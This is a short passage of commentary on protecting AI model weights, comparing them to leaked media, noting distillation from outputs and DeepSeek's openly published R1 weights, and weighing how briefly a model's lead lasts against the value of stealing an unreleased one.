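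Music and films leaked because every buyer received a complete copy. A model stored on a phone or a captured drone has the same weakness. For a model behind an interface, the closer parallel is distillation, in which someone trains another model on its outputs. The new model may be good enough for many users, but its maker does not get the original model's weights.

Muffett also mentions that people were soon running a 671-billion-parameter model on cheap computers. That is the size of DeepSeek's R1, and DeepSeek had published the weights itself, so nobody's security had failed. The example supports his point that a model's advantage may not last long. If free models catch up in about three months, a company gains little by guarding an ordinary model for years. But a thief could do a lot in three months with an unreleased model that nobody else can yet build.
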